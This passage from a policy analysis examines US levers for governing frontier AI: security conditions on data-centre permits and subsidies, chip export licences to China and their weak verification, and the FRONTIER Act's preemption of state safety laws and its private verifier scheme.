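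The state has somewhat more control when the benefit is money. IFP points to the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories and lets the Commerce Department reclaim funds from companies that break its conditions. IFP also suggests releasing energy loans in stages as a project reaches its milestones. IFP proposes this to share the financial risk of delays, but an agency could also add security milestones and withhold a payment until the site had withstood a simulated attack. Withholding payments would work better on energy start-ups than on the largest technology companies, which can borrow elsewhere. But those companies will probably want more sites, and the government could refuse a second fast permit to a company that had neglected security at its first site.

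The checks are the strongest part of the plan. Companies would have to meet existing government standards for handling sensitive data, but IFP accepts that these would not stop the best attackers. It therefore wants agencies such as the NSA and CISA to attack the data centres regularly with the most sophisticated methods known. The tests would not rely on a company's paperwork, and a successful break-in is hard to explain away. But people who can run such tests are scarce, and CISA has since shrunk.

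### Chips in return for oversight

A third possibility is to let companies buy large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight of how they use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes duties that would grow in phases. Companies would begin by telling the government about large training runs in advance, and might later have to submit a risk assessment for each. Security standards would become stricter. The largest data centres would send usage reports to auditors, who would eventually inspect the centres themselves. In the last phase, regulators could block the release of a model that had done badly in independent tests.

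Belfield would offer countries the same bargain, letting them import the chips only if an international agency, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, had certified their rules for frontier AI.

A company receives the benefit with each delivery of chips, and it keeps needing new ones if it wants to stay at the frontier. The government can stop future deliveries but cannot reclaim the computing that a company has already done. If a company replaces a quarter of its chips each year, it would still have half of them two years after the government cut it off. It would be falling behind its rivals, but it would have had plenty of time to finish the training run that worried officials. The threat of stopping deliveries is therefore better at securing routine compliance than at stopping a company that thinks it is one training run away from a breakthrough.

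Detecting violations depends on technology that is not ready. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing else about the work.

The government would also have to restrict American companies' access to these chips before it could offer access as a benefit, because they can already buy them. Ball considers it senseless to limit computing in the domestic economy. He adds that monitoring built into chips would be, at the least, a government-mandated security hole. Inspecting data centres instead would avoid that problem, but his objection to limiting computing applies to the whole scheme. The United States is in a stronger position with foreign buyers because it already requires licences for many chip exports.

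Belfield's bargain is also weaker if developers can build frontier models with fewer chips. He concedes that major algorithmic improvements, or advances in spreading training over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling.

### Two orders on federal land

The US government briefly adopted an exchange of its own. On 14 January 2025, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14141* (2025). It required the Departments of Defense and Energy to look for federal sites where companies could build frontier AI data centres, and to write ten kinds of condition into the leases. On 23 July, President Trump revoked it with *Executive Order 14318* (2025), which also offers federal land to data centres. The table compares the ten conditions with the new order.

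| January lease condition | July order |
|---|---|
| Aim to start building by 2026 and run at full capacity by the end of 2027 | No target dates for projects |
| Buy enough new clean power to match the site's use hour by hour | None; gas and coal equipment can qualify for support |
| Pay all costs, including market value for the land | Not repeated; offers loans, grants and tax incentives |
| Follow security standards for the site and for model weights | "Security and force protection considerations" on military land only |
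| Agree to joint research and risk evaluations with the US AI Safety Institute | None |
| Report investors and exclude those that officials consider a security risk | None |
| Help with regular national-security assessments and sell the government access to models | None |
| Plan to offer spare computing power to small firms | None |
| Explore clean energy on the site | None |
| Buy some American-made chips, or plan to | None; American chip projects can qualify for support |

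The July order kept none of the ten conditions as written. The closest clause is the one on military land, but it protects the base and does not mention model weights. In January, national security was a source of duties for the tenant, but under the July order a project can qualify for benefits solely because it "protects national security." Agencies may still put security terms into individual leases because the order does not forbid it, but they no longer have to.

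The administration explained the change in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), criticizing "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Two of the ten conditions were directly about clean energy, and none was about diversity. The revocation also removed security standards and model evaluations, which the fact sheet does not mention.

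There was a reasonable case for dropping the clean-power condition. IFP had criticised it months earlier because gas turbines were the quickest way to power new data centres. But IFP had also called the January security requirements too weak and asked the new administration to strengthen them while speeding up permits. The July order sped up permits but left out the security requirements, so companies got the benefit without the obligation IFP had proposed alongside it.

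The January conditions were less demanding than the list suggests. A tenant had to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute (later CAISI), but the order set no standard for models to meet. Rules with penalties for poor hardware security were not due until January 2026. President Trump revoked the order after 190 days, before that deadline and long before any of the planned data centres would have been running.

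A signed lease would have been harder to undo. Its conditions, including the one on clean power, would have bound the company even after the order was no longer in effect, unless the government agreed to release the company from them. The company could also have relied on the contract if a new president wanted to change the terms.

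## Chip export licences issued before buyers can be monitored

An export licence for AI chips also has conditions, but the company that must meet most of them is in another country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences. By May 2026, it had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, although it had few inspectors abroad and no reliable way to see what buyers did with the chips after delivery.

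### What a licence asks of the buyer

The exporter, usually the chipmaker, applies for the licence and describes the buyer and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other departments review the application, and BIS can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. BIS used to presume it would refuse licences to export advanced chips to China. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less advanced chips. To qualify, an exporter has to certify several facts. The table lists the main ones and what it would take to check them.

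| Condition | Evidence the exporter supplies | What a real check would take |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is no faster than the application states | Samples tested by an independent laboratory in the United States | The same test |
| Exports to China stay within half of US sales of that chip | Shipment figures | The exporter's own records |
| No military or weapons use | The exporter's confirmation | Access to the buyer's site and usage logs |
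| No remote access for barred users | The buyer's customer-screening procedures and a list of remote users in seven countries | The buyer's customer records |
| Cloud customers keep trained models from undisclosed users | Assurances obtained through the buyer | Probably a tip from an insider |
| The site is physically secure | A description | A visit |

A buyer that wanted to resell the chips inside China would need another licence, which BIS still presumes it would refuse.

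Officials can check the first two conditions thoroughly without leaving the United States. The others depend on what the buyer tells the exporter, and an exporter that unknowingly passes on a lie may have done nothing wrong. BIS promised to confirm the certifications routinely, using "any methods it deems appropriate", but did not name a method. Ansari observes that export controls assume someone can verify how a chip is used after the sale and detect its diversion through other countries, but provide no means of doing either.

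### Inspectors and budget

The traditional way to monitor buyers is an end-use check, in which an officer finds out whether a buyer is using American goods as the licence requires. BIS had 11 export control officers stationed abroad in 2025, according to a bill summary on congress.wiki (2025). The bureau handled tens of thousands of licences and ran checks in 60 countries. The officers have no police powers where they work, so they can inspect a data centre only if the buyer and the host government let them in.

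BIS has grown, but it had to cover every other controlled product as well as chips. Congress's audit office, GAO, found that the bureau's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million and 830 positions, partly to more than double the number of BIS officers abroad. BIS received $235 million, according to Torres's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). For 2027 the administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, which the law firm Sheppard Mullin calls the largest one-year increase in the bureau's history. Even if Congress agrees, the new officers will start work well after BIS issued the licences they are supposed to check.

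### From country tiers to case-by-case approvals

The Biden administration planned to control chip exports worldwide through its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few restrictions; countries under a US arms embargo, including China, were almost shut out; and most of the rest faced limits on quantity. Trusted data-centre operators could become "validated end users" and import chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they met security and reporting standards. The law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney notes in *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) that reviews under the rule would have considered the security requirements a recipient had agreed to.

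A government can also withdraw trusted status. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from an older validated-user programme for other goods, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, after protests from industry and allied governments. It promised a replacement, but BIS did not issue one until November 2026, when it also formally rescinded most of the old rule (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). For eighteen months, companies were unsure which parts of the old rule still applied and, above all, whether Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not lawfully buy.

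### The H200 approvals

On 8 December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia and AMD could sell H200 and MI325X chips to China if the US government received 25 percent of the value. BIS wrote the conditions in January 2026. By 11 May 2026 it had approved 879,868 chips, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million. The public learned these figures only in November, from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026).

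BIS approved only about a quarter of the chips that companies requested, but the records and later reporting raise doubts about how closely it examined the buyers. The committee found that every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), an article on a conservative news site. Exporters that want to make a sale have little reason to report a higher risk.

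The approved buyers included Tencent (150,000 chips), Alibaba (75,000), Baidu (43,000) and BYD (4,000). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, the former US official Chris McGuire called this "astonishing" and asked whether there had been any serious security review. His criticism is less convincing for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, because RedState reports that the Pentagon added them in June, after the approvals. Tencent had been on the list since January 2025, so 17 percent of the approved chips were for a company already listed. The Pentagon's list is also separate from the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying the companies on it.

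New York Times reporters looked for the companies in person and found more basic problems, described in *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026), which The Business Times carried. BIS had approved New Matrix, a 17-month-old company, to assemble H200 chips into servers. Its listed address was an unfinished office with wires hanging from the ceiling, and the building's managers had never heard of the company. Two of its main owners had ties to an investment firm on the Entity List. A second approved assembler, Maginfra, had a small locked room with a few empty desks. It shared staff and patents with Inspur, which the United States had blacklisted for working with the Chinese military. Two approved buyers had links to military suppliers through their owners or executives.

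These links suggest that BIS, or the exporters it relied on, missed things that a visitor could discover in an afternoon. BIS could have avoided this failure through ordinary inspection, without new technology. The links do not prove that anyone diverted a chip.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May 2026, mainly because the Chinese government was discouraging purchases while it promoted domestic chips. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). ByteDance and Tencent then received about 10,000 chips each, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Those 20,000 chips are about 2 percent of the number approved. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

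### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres that served Chinese clients. US officials began investigating in 2024 whether Megaspeed had also smuggled chips into China. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no-sell" list a month later. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

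The legal standard is unlikely to explain the delay, because BIS can blacklist a company for the risk that it will divert chips, without proving that it has. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, a Business Standard report by Eastland and Diaz, quotes BIS as citing that risk. Commerce acted less than four weeks after the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. China calls the accusation groundless. The blacklisting also followed public complaints from the Treasury Secretary, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and before it Commerce had added nobody to the list for more than a year.

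*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. One possible defence of the delay is that a public listing can alert suspects while prosecutors are still collecting evidence. The delay may also have let fewer new chips through than the dates suggest, since Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. But Nvidia's refusal to sell does not bind other sellers or affect the chips Megaspeed already has.

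### The rule on rented chips

A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia without the hardware ever entering China, and BIS had long treated selling computing capacity as a service outside its control. Demand for chips rose in South-East Asia as Chinese companies lost the right to buy the best ones. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) compares withdrawing the diffusion rule to throwing out a working toaster before buying another.

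BIS released the replacement on 16 November and brought it into force three days later. It covers data centres worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many US-owned operators. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

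The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

At 50 percent utilisation, 760 H200s would take about ten months to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, which is too slow for most frontier developers. But the limit applies to one data centre or a group that shares workloads, so a Chinese developer could try to rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators. Ansari describes splitting work among providers as the main weakness of customer checks. Splitting one large training run would be awkward because it needs fast connections between chips, but it would be easy to split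 up the work of answering users' questions or running many small experiments.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers, and to treat a refusal to provide those records as a warning sign. The rule also covers chips installed earlier if their use changes. This gives officials more evidence, but most of it still comes from the operator, which earns money from the customers it checks.

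The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS says renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised operators that had relied on its earlier advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought the law needed to change.

Renting out chips has an advantage over selling them for a government that cannot yet monitor buyers. An operator can cut off a customer in Malaysia within minutes, but US officials cannot switch off an H200 in Shenzhen. The customer would keep whatever it had already trained but could not go on using the chips. The United States nevertheless approved sales to China in January and restricted rentals in November.

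### What a location check can prove

Smugglers often import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China. A location check would reveal some of this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the leading method, which works as follows:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip answers with a digital signature that only it can produce.
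3. The server measures how long the answer took.
4. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time sets a maximum distance.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If t is the time for the round trip, the maximum distance is:

d = 200,000 × t ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's answer 10 milliseconds after contacting it. The chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, or 1,500 if the signal travels by radio at the full speed of light. The nearest part of China is almost 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip cannot be in China.

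A slow answer proves much less about where a chip is. After 30 milliseconds the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which includes southern China, but it could also be nearby on a congested network. The server would have to repeat the test and use the fastest answer. A chip that does not answer at all may have been smuggled, or it may be broken or switched off. The method also fails if someone can extract a chip's secret key and use it to answer from another machine.

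With regular location checks, investigators might have learned within days whether Megaspeed's chips had disappeared from its data centres. But the checks would not have shown who was renting the chips that stayed there or what they were being used for.

They would also do little to enforce the H200 licences, since those chips are meant to be in China. Even with a perfect signal, an inspector could not distinguish an approved company's data centre from a military laboratory across the street. In October 2026, Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has been on the Entity List since 2001, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier, according to a Reuters investigation described in Financial Express' *China military-linked university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist*. Nobody has established where the supplier got them. The university had also signed contracts with Chinese companies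 to rent capacity on Nvidia chips. An inspector would need the rental companies' customer records to detect that kind of use.

The Chip Security Act would require location checks for advanced chips sold abroad. It would also require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion and the Commerce Department to study further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The bill does not prescribe a method for the checks. Modern Nvidia chips can already prove their identity, so the checks may not have to wait for new hardware, whereas a trustworthy compute meter would. Nvidia has said it will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are.

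The Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but was not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. The same package contains the AI Overwatch Act. According to Lau and colleagues, the revised version of that act would bar Chinese customers from ever buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

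### The exporters' case for early approval

Nvidia once had about 95 percent of China's market for advanced chips, which Huang estimated could be worth $50 billion in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Huang argues that continued sales keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology. The government made a similar case in January, when Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

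This argument has some merit, because engineers write software for a particular kind of chip and switching is expensive. If American companies had to wait several years for dependable monitoring, their customers might rebuild their systems around chips from Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, and never return. The United States would then lose both the sales and the ability to threaten to cut off supply.

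The approvals did little to test the argument, because Beijing let in so few chips. An American licence cannot preserve market share if the buyer's government does not want the product, and Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero.

The argument is also weaker while Huawei cannot meet demand. Tom's Hardware describes a leaked transcript in which the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, said he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips for training and received 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. The article also gives Huawei's total capacity for the year as roughly 750,000 chips, fewer than the number BIS approved for export. If those figures are right, Huawei can sell every chip it makes whether or not Nvidia is in the market. An imported H200 would then add to China's computing power without taking a sale from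 Huawei, which is what critics of the exports fear.

Keeping engineers used to Nvidia's software is therefore a reason to allow some sales, but it does not require selling 880,000 chips. A few thousand chips for each company would let its programmers keep using Nvidia's tools while BIS checked whether the company existed and how it used the chips.

### Before and after shipment

The difference between approval and delivery matters more for chips than for most benefits. A government that changes its mind before shipment can revoke the licence and stop the goods. The US government has an unusually good opportunity to do this with the H200, because the chips are made in Taiwan but have to pass through the United States for testing and collection of the government's 25 percent. Once the chips are in China, the government can fine the exporter or refuse future sales, but the buyer still has them.

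The buyer can also use the chips faster than officials can investigate. In the first section's example, a training run at 3.6 times the EU threshold took twelve weeks on 10,000 H100s. The H200s that ByteDance received could finish the same run in about the same time. Eighteen months passed between Commerce's request for Megaspeed's sales records and the blacklisting, which is long enough for six such runs.

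When Congress published the H200 records in November 2026, almost all of the approved chips had not yet reached China. The United States could therefore reconsider the approvals without losing much, but mainly because Beijing had held up the deliveries. China's planning agency had approved each purchase individually and let the first companies bring about 10,000 chips each into the mainland. China was thus staging the deliveries more carefully than the United States was.

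BIS could do the same by releasing chips in batches and inspecting the buyer between them. Suppose the invented regulator with 40 technical staff were responsible for ten buyers, each approved for 75,000 chips. If it released them 10,000 at a time, each buyer would receive eight batches, the last of 5,000, with seven inspections in between. At two people for a week per inspection, the work would take:

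10 × 7 × 2 = 140 person-weeks

That is 16 percent of the 880 person-weeks the invented regulator has for reviews each year. A buyer that diverted its first batch would have 10,000 chips instead of 75,000. An inspector could still miss a well-hidden military customer, and the Chinese government might refuse inspections. But if it refused them after the first batch, the United States would still control the other 65,000 chips.

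## Nationwide commitments that are hard to reverse

The United States can still hold back most of the chips it has approved for China, because they would leave in separate shipments. But a national law that preempts (displaces) state laws on the same matter normally applies in all fifty states on the same day. If it works badly, states have no rules of their own to fall back on, and replacing it takes another Act of Congress. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, would preempt state laws in this way.

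### How a policy becomes locked in

Lock-in occurs when a policy becomes too costly to reverse, even if people know it works badly. It often begins with investment. Repealing an audit rule, for example, would waste what developers and auditors had spent on staff and training, so even a company that once opposed the rule may later prefer to keep it.

People who gain from a policy also defend it. The US Food and Drug Administration gives companies that develop treatments for rare childhood diseases a voucher they can sell or use to get faster review of another drug. Congress once let the programme lapse and took more than a year to restore it. Shockey reports in *Florida, Colorado Lawmakers Introduce Bill To Permanently Extend Rare Childhood Disease Drug* that biotechnology trade groups now support making it permanent, because investors hesitate when a programme might expire before a drug is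 ready. The programme may deserve their support. Companies have brought treatments for 47 of these diseases to market since it began, and only four had an approved treatment before. But the companies would have much the same reason to defend the programme if it stopped working.

Courts protect people who relied on the law as it stood. A government that breaks a contract may owe damages, and judges are reluctant to abandon an established reading of a statute when Congress could amend it instead. States face an extra risk in preemption cases. Judges used to presume that Congress did not intend to displace state law, but the Congressional Research Service notes that in 2016 the Supreme Court stopped applying this presumption to statutes that expressly displace state law.

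Regulators lose staff and skill when their rules no longer apply. If a national law took over the work of New York's new office for frontier developers, the staff would move to other subjects or other employers. If that law were later repealed, the office would regain its power but have few people who knew how to use it.

Legislators can limit lock-in with a sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless they renew it. Supporters of the policy then have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its critics have to win one to end it.

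### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into tiers by training compute, revenue and spending on AI development. It counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliated companies. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
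| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; undergo a yearly audit; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed independent verifier, which reports at least every six months |

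The auditor checks whether a company follows its own safety plan, while the verifier judges whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. Judging this takes far more skill, so the bill requires verification only of the largest companies.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank FAI, supports the bill but points out a gap in the tiers. Because a company must meet both financial tests, one that had spent well over $10 billion on research but had not yet sold anything would not need a verifier. With revenue below $50 million, it would not have to publish a safety plan either. King would put a company in the top tier if it met either test.

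### When each part would start

The bill sets several clocks, and preemption would start before most of the duties that are meant to replace state law.

| Time after the Act becomes law | What starts |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Preemption; reports on new models |
| Within 180 days | Rules for safety plans and for licensing verifiers; a channel for incident reports |
| One year | Safety plans, audits and registration for large developers |
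| One year after the first suitable verifier is licensed | Very large developers must have a verifier |

Section 9, which displaces state law, has no start date, so it would take effect on enactment, as federal laws do by default. Under Section 5, the verifier duty would begin only once a verifier with room for a client had been licensed, but the section sets no deadline for issuing that first licence. If the Commerce Department finished its licensing rules on time and licensed a verifier the same day, the duty would begin about 18 months after enactment. If licensing took another year, the duty would begin about two and a half years after enactment. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that preemption would be immediate while the market for verifiers would take years to develop.

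How much regulatory power states would lose in the meantime depends on the meaning of "new" in Section 9. The section bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. King takes the phrase to mean obligations in new state laws. On that reading, California could keep enforcing SB 53, its existing frontier safety law, but could not strengthen it.

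Rep. Lori Trahan's office, however, says the clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If a court agreed, those states could no longer require developers to publish safety plans, and the federal duty to publish them might not begin for another year. States would also stop receiving incident reports up to 180 days before the federal reporting channel opened. Developers would still have to report on each new model they released, because that federal duty would begin without delay.

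States may repeal or narrow their laws before a court decides what the word means. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Congress could avoid much of the problem by displacing state law on each subject only when the matching federal duty begins, and by stating whether existing laws remain in force.

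### A market that does not exist yet

The bill relies on private verifiers because its sponsors doubt that a federal agency can keep up with the technology. Fathom, the non-profit that promotes this model, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods without waiting for Congress to rewrite a statute. King adds that former AI company engineers and insurance specialists could set up verification firms, and that each firm would have a reputation to protect.

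Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would have to find that every element of the applicant's plan was adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Some of those risks, such as loss of control, still have no accepted measure. An official who took the requirement literally might therefore not license anyone for a long time, while one under pressure to start the scheme might approve a weak plan.

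The starting condition is also badly designed, because the arrival of a single verifier would start a one-year deadline for every very large developer. Suppose six of the ten companies in the invented regulator's country were very large, and the first verifier could take two clients. If no other verifier appeared within the year, four companies would be in breach through no fault of their own. Each could face penalties of up to $1 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year for the four together. The government would probably choose not to collect the penalties, so officials would be ignoring violations as soon as the duty took effect.

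The verifier's report would go to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, which makes it hard for the company to suppress. The company would have 14 days to describe how it was responding to each recommendation, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge that response. The bill would penalise a company that failed to answer, but regulations would mostly determine when corrections are compulsory. Fathom wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix problems before an [emergency order](#) becomes necessary.

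The bill also shields verifiers from claims over catastrophic harm caused by a model they assessed, unless wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. This may help attract firms to a risky business, but it leaves the loss of a licence as the main penalty for careless work. As in Ball's scheme, officials will hesitate to revoke a licence while there are only one or two verifiers. By the time there are enough verifiers, the industry will have clients, employees and legal protection to defend.

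The Government Accountability Office (GAO) would report to Congress every year on how many verifiers there were, how much work they could take on and how independent they were of the AI industry. But preemption would continue even if GAO found no verifiers.

### Thresholds that can only rise

The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them every two years and take account of improvements in algorithms. But such improvements are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, because they let developers build equally capable models with too little compute to be covered by the law.

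A power only to raise the compute threshold has advantages. It stops an agency from extending its authority to small companies without a vote in Congress, and it lets officials drop duties for models that are no longer unusual. King would still let the Under Secretary raise or lower the threshold, and would prefer that the law could also cover models with strong results on dangerous-capability tests.

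The larger problem is that preemption would apply more broadly than the federal duties. Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives text protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, whatever its size. A state could therefore be barred from requiring a safety audit of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, even though no federal audit would be required. Each time the Under Secretary raised the compute threshold, more models would fall into this gap.

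The gap may extend beyond catastrophic risks. The part on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", with no minimum level of harm. If a state required the maker of a small medical model to report injuries to patients, the company could argue in court that federal law forbids the requirement. ARI warns that the clause could apply to laws protecting patients and consumers. Congress could close most of the gap by overriding state duties only for developers that have the matching federal duty.

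### From ten years to three to no limit

Congress has considered several versions of preemption since 2025, and the time limit did not simply get shorter.

| Proposal | State laws displaced | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | AI laws in general | Ten years |
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws on the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in three areas | None |
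| Planned rewrite, November 2026 | Only laws weaker than the federal one | No bill text yet |

Senator Ted Cruz's moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws without putting federal safety duties in their place. The Senate removed it from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a precedent, but the Center for American Progress (2025) notes that this law covered one well-defined subject, taxes on internet access, and had a sunset clause. Congress passed it in 1998 with a three-year limit, but renewed it several times and made it permanent in 2016.

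The June 2026 draft, called the Great American AI Act, tied a benefit for developers, a freeze on state laws, to their duties on transparency and audits. Both would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft would also have given CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, $300 million over those three years.

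The FRONTIER Act dropped the June draft's three-year limit, so Section 9 has no expiry date. ARI criticises the bill for permanently restricting states. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) still described the old limit in September. The new bill also leaves out the money for CAISI, and its only fees on developers would fund the registration scheme.

In exchange, the bill displaces far fewer state laws. At least one critic seems to have cared more about this than about the time limit. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. King quotes him calling the July bill by far the best AI safety bill anyone had introduced. A permanent law with a narrow scope can be better than a temporary one that stops states from regulating almost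 anything about how companies build AI, though the narrow scope does not help if Congress has made a mistake within it.

### The case for one national rule

A company usually trains a model once and offers it throughout the country, so conflicting state rules on how to build it are hard to comply with. King argues that such rules could force a company to make separate products for different states or to leave some states altogether. Even laws that agree can require a company to file much the same report several times. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, Obernolte promises developers "clear rules of the road" and stresses that the bill focuses on the largest companies and most advanced models.

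The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to what companies would save if Congress preempted a few frontier safety laws.

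The argument is stronger for verification. If ten states each licensed their own verifiers, a developer might have to show unpublished models and security plans to ten sets of outsiders. That would multiply the cost and give people more chances to steal or leak the models. It would also occupy scarce specialists with repeated reviews of the same company.

Trahan argues that a single rule can have more than one enforcer. Her office compared the June draft to the Clean Air Act, under which states help enforce federal standards, so that the federal government "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act keeps this idea by letting state attorneys general choose to receive incident reports and sue developers, though they would have to give way if the federal attorney general sued over the same violation. This would also slow the loss of skill in the states,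 because their lawyers would keep working on such cases.

### What states say they would lose

States answer that they acted when Congress did not. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, describes them as laboratories that test policies where no federal ones exist, and finds no evidence that AI companies cannot comply with existing state laws. Butler heads EPIC, a privacy group that campaigns against preemption.

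The history of the frontier laws supports him in part. New York's first version differed from California's in its definitions, duties and penalties, but an amendment brought the two much closer together, according to the IAPP. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites lawyers who found that the June federal draft appeared to draw on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. So the patchwork of frontier laws is less of a burden today than its critics suggest. Displacing these particular laws would also change little at first, since the federal duties would resemble them. The harm would come later, when a state noticed a new problem and could not act on it.

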